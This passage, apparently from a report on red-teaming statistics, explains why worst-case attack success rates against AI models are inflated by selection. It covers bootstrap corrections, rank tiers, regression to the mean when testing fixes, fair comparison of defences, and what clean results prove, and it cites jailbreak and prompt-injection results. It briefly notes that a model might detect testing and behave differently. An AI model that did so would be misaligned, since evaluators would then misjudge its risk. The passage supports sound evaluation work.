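2. Draw *m* tasks at random, allowing repeats. If all the attacks share one task list, take every attack's result on each drawn task, which preserves the correlation between attacks.
3. Find the attack with the highest score on the drawn tasks, and subtract its score on the full list from its score on the drawn tasks.
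4. Repeat this several thousand times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(*m*/*N*) and subtract the result from the top score.

An ordinary bootstrap, which draws *N* tasks, tends to correct too little when attacks have similar scores, because it treats the measured gaps between them as real when they are partly luck. Drawing fewer tasks adds noise relative to those gaps, so near-equal attacks swap ranks more often, as they would in fresh screens. The square root in the last step scales the extra noise back down.

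In the common example, each attack has its own ten tasks, so the team draws seven results from each attack separately. On average, the winner of a draw scores 76% on the drawn tasks and just under 50% on all ten. Multiplying the difference of about 27 points by √0.7 gives a correction of 22 points. Subtracting this from the top score gives 38%, close to the result from shrinkage.

Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks from five families. The corrections to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and exceeded one point on seven benchmarks. The largest correction was on a benchmark with only 50 tasks and 81 models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, two of the 173 systems tied for the top score of 79.2%, which the method lowered to 78.3%.

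To test the correction, the researchers split each benchmark in half 200 times. They ranked the models and estimated the correction on one half, then scored the selected models on the other. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73. They also compared four methods in a simulation, based on SWE-bench Verified, in which the true rates were known.

| Method | Average overstatement of the top score | Typical size of the error |
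|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.41 points | 1.97 points |
| Shrinkage with success counts | 1.10 points | 1.75 points |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 points | 1.62 points |
| Bootstrap with fewer tasks | 0.21 points | 1.55 points |
| Repeated splitting | 0.06 points | 1.64 points |

Shrinkage probably did poorly because the 173 systems differed greatly overall but were nearly equal at the top. When the overall spread is large, the method shrinks any lead only slightly, even among nearly equal leaders. A red-team pool with many failed attacks and a few strong ones could cause the same problem. Repeated splitting removed the most bias, but its corrections varied more from one simulated benchmark to the next. Even the best method reduced the typical error by only about a fifth, because removing the average overstatement leaves most of the ordinary noise.

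### What goes wrong with ten tasks

All 14 benchmarks had at least 50 tasks, and the correction already worked unevenly on the smallest ones. In the split test, two benchmarks left only 25 tasks for ranking. On one, the top score was 7.8 points too high, and the correction removed 4.6 points. On the other, the top score was 4.4 points too high, and the correction removed 5.9.

Ten tasks are too few for this method, because the theory requires the number of tasks in each draw, *m*, to be large but still small compared with the total, *N*. Drawing seven of the ten tasks meets neither condition. If 20 attacks all have a true success rate of 30%, the normal approximation puts the inflation at 27 points and the average correction at about 19, so the corrected score would still be about 8 points too high.

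The bootstrap also resamples only the results observed in the screen. If an attack succeeded on all ten tasks, every draw gives it a 100% success rate. When no other attack comes close, the correction is zero, although the attack's true rate could easily be 80%.

The method can also overcorrect. Xu and colleagues simulated two models with true rates of 50% and 60% on 500 tasks. The better model almost always scored higher, so the real inflation was below 0.01 points, but the method subtracted 0.18 points. With draws of *N*<sup>0.6</sup> tasks, which is 41 of the 500, it subtracted 0.82 points. The best draw size depends on how close the candidates' true rates are, which the team doesn't know.

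Resampling also repeats any consistent error by the judge, just as a second screen would.

### Reporting a leading group instead of a winner

The same draws show how secure an attack's first place is. In the common example, the winner comes first in only about 27% of draws, and each of the four runners-up in 12% or 13%. On SWE-bench Verified, the two tied leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of draws, and the system behind them in 26.4%.

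Xu and colleagues turn these results into rank intervals. A model's 80% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 10% of its ranks across the draws. For both leaders on SWE-bench Verified, the interval runs from first to sixth place. To form tiers, they go down the ranking and add each model to the current tier if all the intervals in it would still share at least one rank. Otherwise, the model starts the next tier.

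The leading tier on SWE-bench Verified contains 13 of the 173 systems, and 12 of the 14 benchmarks have more than one model in theirs. In the common example, a red team could likewise report the top-scoring attack and those with the closest scores as a group, which would be more honest than naming one attack as the worst case.

The size of a tier depends on analytic choices that the data don't determine. With 95% intervals, the leading tier grows from 13 systems to 24. When the researchers allowed results on problems from the same software repository to be correlated, the tier shrank to four, while the correction to the top score hardly changed. Tiers based on red-team tasks built from a few scenarios could be just as sensitive. The intervals describe the draws and don't guarantee that every model's true rank lies inside them.

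For planning the next screen, Xu and colleagues give a rule for the number of tasks,

*N* ≥ (δ/ε)²,

where ε is the inflation that the team will tolerate and δ is the estimated inflation multiplied by the square root of the current number of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, δ is about 25 points, so limiting the expected inflation to one point would take about 630 tasks, and limiting it to half a point about 2,520. (This δ uses the correction for first place alone, 1.12 points. The 0.9 points above average the corrections for first and second place because of the tie.) Red teams may need many more tasks for the same precision. For 20 equal, independent attacks with a true rate of 30%, δ is about 86 points, and even a tolerance of five points requires about 290 tasks per attack.

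### Choosing a method

The table applies every method to the example, where the winner succeeded on six of ten tasks.

| Method | Estimate of the winner's true rate | 95% lower bound | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 60% | 30% | An attack named before the screen |
| Shrinkage | 40% | 26% | Many attacks whose true rates form one group |
| Simultaneous bound | None | 17% | A full count of the candidates |
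| Conditional | 51% | Below zero | A clear lead over the runner-up |
| Hybrid | 51% | 12% | A full count and roughly normal scores |
| Randomised, *q* = 1 | 43% | Roughly 10% | Willingness to draw the winner at random |
| Bootstrap, 7 of 10 tasks | 38% | None | Far more than ten tasks |

The randomised figures assume that the draw names the top scorer.

Shrinkage is the most practical way to get a best guess from a screen like this one, provided the team also reports how the result changes with *t*. To claim a minimum success rate for the attack, the simultaneous bound is safer because it doesn't depend on the distribution of true rates. The bootstrap makes sense when all the attacks share a list of a few hundred tasks, and it can then also identify which attacks are statistically indistinguishable from the winner. Conditional methods are worth the effort mainly when the identity of the winner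 matters and its lead is large.

No method can narrow the answer much when there are only ten tasks. After correction, the example supports saying that the winning attack sometimes works, and perhaps that it works about 40% of the time. The strongest candidate could still have a true success rate of up to 85%, so the example doesn't show that the target resists the pool.

Other problems remain even if the screen had many tasks. If the team tuned its attacks on the screening tasks, none of these methods can separate the resulting specialisation from real strength. If the team can't say how many variants it tried or how it chose between them, the simultaneous and conditional methods lack reliable inputs, and shrinkage and the bootstrap account only for the variants in the table. In these cases, the team should report the top score only as a count of results on the tested tasks, and should not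 estimate performance on other tasks until someone can run the attack again.

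## Using and reporting the result

After a red team reports a worst-case score, the developer usually tries to lower it. The reported score then becomes the baseline for judging the fix. If that baseline is inflated, a useless fix can look effective.

### A fix that does nothing

In a screen of 20 attacks that each have a true success rate of 30% and run on ten tasks, the winner scores 58% on average. If the developer then changes the target in a way that doesn't affect this attack, and the team reruns it on 50 new tasks, it will succeed about 30% of the time, as it would have before the change. But the developer could honestly report that the measured rate has almost halved.

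In more than 99% of screens like this one, the attack's second score is lower than its first. Even a change that made the target worse, raising the attack's true success rate from 30% to 40%, would look like an 18-point improvement on average.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. An extreme measurement is usually extreme partly by luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next measurement. Medical researchers have to allow for it because, as *The need to control for regression to the mean* explains, people tend to seek treatment when their symptoms are at their worst. Many would soon feel better without it. *Implementation Science Workshop* has the closest parallel to a list of worst attacks, in its discussion of programmes for the patients who use the most health care in a given year. Those patients are likely to use less the next year, whether or not a programme helps them.

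Medical trials account for regression to the mean by including a control group, whose symptoms also regress. A red team can do the same by keeping a copy of the unfixed target and running the attack on both versions with the same new tasks. In the example, the attack succeeds about 30% of the time on both versions, and the difference between them averages zero. If a fix lowers the success rate from 30% to 15%, the team needs about 120 shared tasks to detect the drop with 80% power when results on the two versions are uncorrelated, and about 60 when their correlation is 0.5.

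Medical researchers sometimes give each patient both the treatment and the control in separate periods. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* notes that this may not be feasible if the treatment has lasting effects. Red teams rarely have that problem, since they can reset the target between runs, but the developer must keep the old version available.

Rerunning only the fixed target on the old screening tasks is not enough to show that a fix works. In the earlier example, a rerun on the same ten tasks averaged 44% without any fix, so a useless fix would appear to improve the result by 14 points.

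Choosing among several fixes causes the opposite error. If a developer tries ten useless fixes, each on its own 50 tasks, the lowest of the ten measured rates will average about 20%, although the true rate is still 30%. The chosen fix therefore needs a new test as well.

A side-by-side test shows only whether the fix stops one attack. In CAISI's hijacking exercise, for example, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, but not the new attacks developed for it. To learn whether the target has become safer overall, a developer should also have the team develop new attacks against the fixed version.

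### Comparing two defences

A similar error arises when a buyer compares two defences by their worst-case scores. Suppose every attack has a true success rate of 30% against both defences. One team tries 100 attacks on the first defence and another tries five on the second, with 20 tasks per attack. The top scores will average 57% for the first defence and 42% for the second. If the attacks' results are independent, the more heavily tested defence will look weaker in about 92% of such comparisons. A developer can therefore improve its worst-case score by trying fewer attacks.

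Held-out tasks solve only part of this problem, because a larger pool is also more likely to contain a strong attack. If true success rates are normally distributed with a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 10 points, the strongest of 100 attacks averages 55% and the strongest of five averages 42%. Even with perfect measurement, two equally good defences would differ by 13 points on average if one were tested against 100 attacks and the other against five.

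Two defences being compared should face the same attacks, or attack teams with the same time and budget. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a test of defences for AI agents, runs every defence on the same tasks against the same fixed attacks. This makes the comparison fair, but it excludes attackers who adapt to each defence.

In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested 19 attacks on 100 tasks, chose five, and ran defences against those five. Since every defence faced the same attacks, the size of the attack pool couldn't favour any of them. But Luo and Han seem to have used the same 100 tasks to choose the attacks and to score the defences. If the scores without a defence came from the selection round, regression to the mean would account for part of the measured benefit. That part is probably small, because the chosen attacks broke 91% to 100% of the tasks on the two models used to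 compare defences, and success rates that high vary little by chance.

The number of tries per task also has to match, because it can change which attack is the worst case. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on 200 tasks. The first succeeded on more tasks than the second within five tries (60.5% vs. 43.5%) but on fewer within 100 (91.5% vs. 96.0%), though the gap at 100 tries is only nine tasks and could be due to chance.

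### Is it safer to overstate the risk?

Some people might argue that a red team should prefer a score that is too high to one that is too low, because a missed failure can do far more harm than a false alarm.

Regulators of health risks have long reasoned this way. In *The Perils of Prudence*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986) describe an agency with two sets of assumptions, one implying one cancer case per 100,000 people and the other implying one per 10,000. They write that most agencies would use the higher figure even if it were much less likely to be accurate, and argue that this practice distorts regulation. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) objects to the strong form of that principle on related grounds, because every option, including inaction, creates some risk.

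Overstating an attack's success rate does little harm when the team uses it only to decide whether to investigate. If a day's work could uncover a serious failure, the team should do it whether the attack succeeds 58% or 30% of the time.

It fails when a developer has to decide what to fix first. Say the team screened 100 attacks that make the target leak data, using ten tasks each, and five attacks that make it send unauthorised payments, using 100 tasks each. Every data attack has a true success rate of 20% and every payment attack has one of 40%. The top scores will average about 55% for data leaks and 46% for payments. A developer who goes by these scores will fix the data leaks first and leave the more frequent failure in place for longer. (The developer should also consider how much harm each failure does, but a wrong success rate distorts that calculation too.)

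Overstatement also makes it hard to tell whether a target is improving, because the inflation depends on how many attacks and tasks are tested. If 20 attacks all have a true success rate of 30%, testing each on 100 tasks instead of ten lowers the average top score from 58% to 39%. A developer who expanded the test this way between two releases would seem to have made the target much more resistant to attack without changing it. Testing 100 attacks instead of 20, on ten tasks each, would raise the average top score from 58% to 68%.

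The same bias affects release thresholds. Suppose a rule blocks a release if any attack reaches a 50% success rate, and every attack has a true rate of 30% against the target. The target would fail 96% of the time with 20 attacks each run on ten tasks, but almost never with five attacks each run on 100 tasks. People may respond to repeated false alarms by raising the threshold, which would then be too lenient for a properly measured score.

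It is better to keep the estimate unbiased and be cautious in the decision rule. For example, a developer can require the upper end of the held-out interval to be below the threshold, not just the estimate. If an attack succeeds on 60 of 200 held-out tasks, the estimate is 30% and the upper end is 37%. The gap between the two shrinks as the evidence improves, and trying more weak attacks doesn't change it.

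### Mistaking a corrected score for a ceiling

A reader who sees a worst case of 58% corrected to 30% may wrongly conclude that no attack succeeds more than 30% of the time. The correction removes luck from the score of one attack but doesn't account for attacks that the team didn't try.

Longer tests often find attacks that shorter ones miss. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries, but only 66% at the largest budget. In the 500-round attack campaigns described in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), the strongest defences that relied on the model itself held for 247 to 277 rounds and then failed almost completely. A careful 200-round test would have missed those failures, and no statistical correction to its results could have revealed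 them.

### What it proves when every attack fails

Sometimes no attack works at all. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result should change a reader's mind. The calculation compares two possibilities, that the target has an elevated risk and that its risk is acceptable. Let *q*<sub>1</sub> be the chance that one trial finds a failure if the risk is elevated, and *q*<sub>0</sub> the chance if it is acceptable. After *n* independent trials without a failure, the odds of elevated risk are multiplied by

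[(1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>) / (1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>)]<sup>*n*</sup>.

With 520 test prompts, a *q*<sub>1</sub> of 1% and a *q*<sub>0</sub> of 0.5%, this factor is 0.07. A reader who began with even odds should now put the chance of elevated risk at about 7%. If both rates are ten times lower, the factor is 0.77 and the chance only falls to about 43%. A clean result can therefore be almost worthless as evidence about rare failures, even when it would be strong evidence about common ones.

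Kaur also points out that with 520 prompts and a *q*<sub>1</sub> of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. Both results favour the lower rate, because an elevated risk of 1% would produce about five failures. The comparison doesn't mean a clean result elsewhere can cancel out a proven failure.

When a team adapts its attack after each response, the whole campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 prompts. An independent repetition would need a different expert or a fresh start. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign would succeed 90% of the time against a risky model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, so a failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is risky by a factor of nine. If the success rate against an acceptable model were 85% instead, a failure would cut those odds by only a third.

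To estimate *q*<sub>1</sub>, a team needs a positive control, a model it knows has the failure. If the attacks don't work on that model either, their failure on the real target proves little. Measuring *q*<sub>1</sub> well takes many campaigns. If nine of ten succeed on the control, the 95% interval runs from about 55% to almost 100%. At the lower end, with *q*<sub>0</sub> still at 10%, a failed campaign only halves the odds. The control may also exaggerate how well the campaign works if the real target detects the testing and behaves differently. Estimating *q*<sub>0</sub> is harder still, because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable.

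The threshold for the factor depends on how harmful each error is. If deploying an unsafe model is *L* times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds of elevated risk are *O*, Kaur's rule is to deploy only if the factor is at most 1/(*L* × *O*). With *L* at 100 and even odds, the threshold is 0.01. Two failed campaigns of the better kind give a factor of 1/81, or about 0.012, which is slightly too high, so the team needs a third failed campaign before deploying.

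### A complete plan

A team with about 1,100 runs could combine staged elimination with a held-out test. It screens 20 attacks on 20 tasks, tests the five best on 100 new tasks, and runs the winner on 200 held-out tasks, always with one run per task. The table shows the expected results when all the attacks have a true rate of 30% and when a single attack has a rate of 50%.

| Stage | Runs | All attacks at 30% | One attack at 50%, the rest at 30% |
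|---|---|---|---|
| 20 attacks on 20 tasks | 400 | Top score averages 50%, 20 points too high | The strong attack reaches the final five 86% of the time |
| 5 finalists on 100 new tasks | 500 | Top score averages 35%, 5 points too high | If it is among the five, it wins 99% of the time |
| 1 winner on 200 held-out tasks | 200 | Score averages 30%, with a margin of ±6 points | Score averages 50% if the strong attack won, with a margin of ±7 points |

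The plan finds the strong attack about 85% of the time. Choosing the winner straight after the first stage would find it 51% of the time, and dividing the first 900 runs equally among all 20 attacks would find it about 80% of the time. These figures assume that the attacks' results are independent.

The plan needs 320 different tasks, and writing them may cost more than the runs. If the developer already has a fix by the last stage, the winning attack can also be run on the fixed target. This takes 200 more runs but no new tasks, as long as the people who made the fix have not seen the held-out tasks.

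The team could report an invented result like this:

> The target was version 3.2 of the assistant, with its standard instructions and tools. The red team wrote 65 attack variants, dropped 45 after trials on eight practice tasks, and screened the other 20 on 20 new tasks. It then ran the five highest scorers on 100 further tasks and chose the best by a rule it had set in advance. The chosen attack succeeded on 11 of 20 tasks in the screen, 47 of 100 in the second round, and 88 of 200 held-out tasks (44%, with a 95% interval from 37% to 51%). The team ran each attack once per task. A language model judged the runs, using the criteria in the appendix. Two people who had not seen its verdicts labelled all 88 recorded successes and a random 50 of the recorded failures. Their labels differed from the model's on four successes and one failure, which would put the true rate at about 43%. The team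 did not test repeated tries, and stronger attacks may exist.

### What a report should state

A reader can check a worst-case score only if the report includes these facts:

1. The number of attacks and variants that the team tried, including those it abandoned, and which tasks it used when it dropped them.
2. The number of tasks in each round, where they came from, and how many distinct scenarios they cover.
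3. The number of runs per task, and whether the success rate is the share of runs that succeeded or the share of tasks with at least one success.
4. The rule for choosing the reported attack, and whether the team set the rule before it saw the results.
5. The judge, including its version, instructions and cutoff, and how often it disagreed with human labels.
6. The held-out score beside the screening score, both as counts, with an interval for the held-out score.

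If no attack succeeded, the report should add the result of a positive control. If it compares targets or defences, it should state the attack effort spent on each.

Published advice covers parts of this list. Wan and colleagues recommend stating what counts as harm, and considering results from more than one judge when comparing attacks or models. Chouldechova and colleagues ask for the judge's error rates separately for each target and attack.

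An exact count can still be ambiguous if its unit is unclear. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports four harmful cases among 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, so a reader can calculate the share of prompts that led to a harmful response but not the share of responses that were harmful. In a preliminary review of nine documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator.

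### Checking three published results

Anthropic's July 2026 results for Claude Opus 5 include the number of attempts. Schneier quotes a success rate of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. According to TechFeed, the benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks selected for working in many settings. The attacks seem to have been selected before the test, so the winner's curse is probably not a problem. But these figures don't show how large the original pool of attacks was or how accurate the judge is. With only 28 scenarios, the rate on new scenarios could also be quite different, however many attacks the benchmark contains.

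The same attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 16.5% of cases against Muse Spark, the most robust model from another developer. This is a partial positive control because it shows that the attacks can still break a current model. But the 2.0% rate is for an existing collection of attacks, and attacks developed specifically for Opus 5 might succeed more often.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios are independent, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is 2.8%. By Kaur's formula, the result cuts the odds of a 10% failure rate relative to a 5% rate by a factor of about 1,000, but it only halves the odds of a 1% rate relative to a 0.5% rate. The result is therefore too weak to justify "solved" for an agent that might visit thousands of hostile pages.

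CAISI's 2026 account of the 13-model competition reports at least one success against every model, a claim that needs no correction for selection. CAISI also writes that participants found far more successful attacks against some models than others. Readers need the full paper to check that comparison, since it describes the scenarios, judging and choice of attacks for the reruns. The reruns used the original scenarios, so they don't provide a held-out score.

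NIST's September 2025 summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, states that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under "a common jailbreaking technique", compared with 8% for US models. It doesn't state how many requests or techniques the evaluators tried, how they chose this technique, or who judged the responses. Luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 86 points, but if the evaluators chose the technique because it worked well on DeepSeek's model, that choice would exaggerate the gap. A different technique might also work better against the US models, so 8% may not be their worst case.
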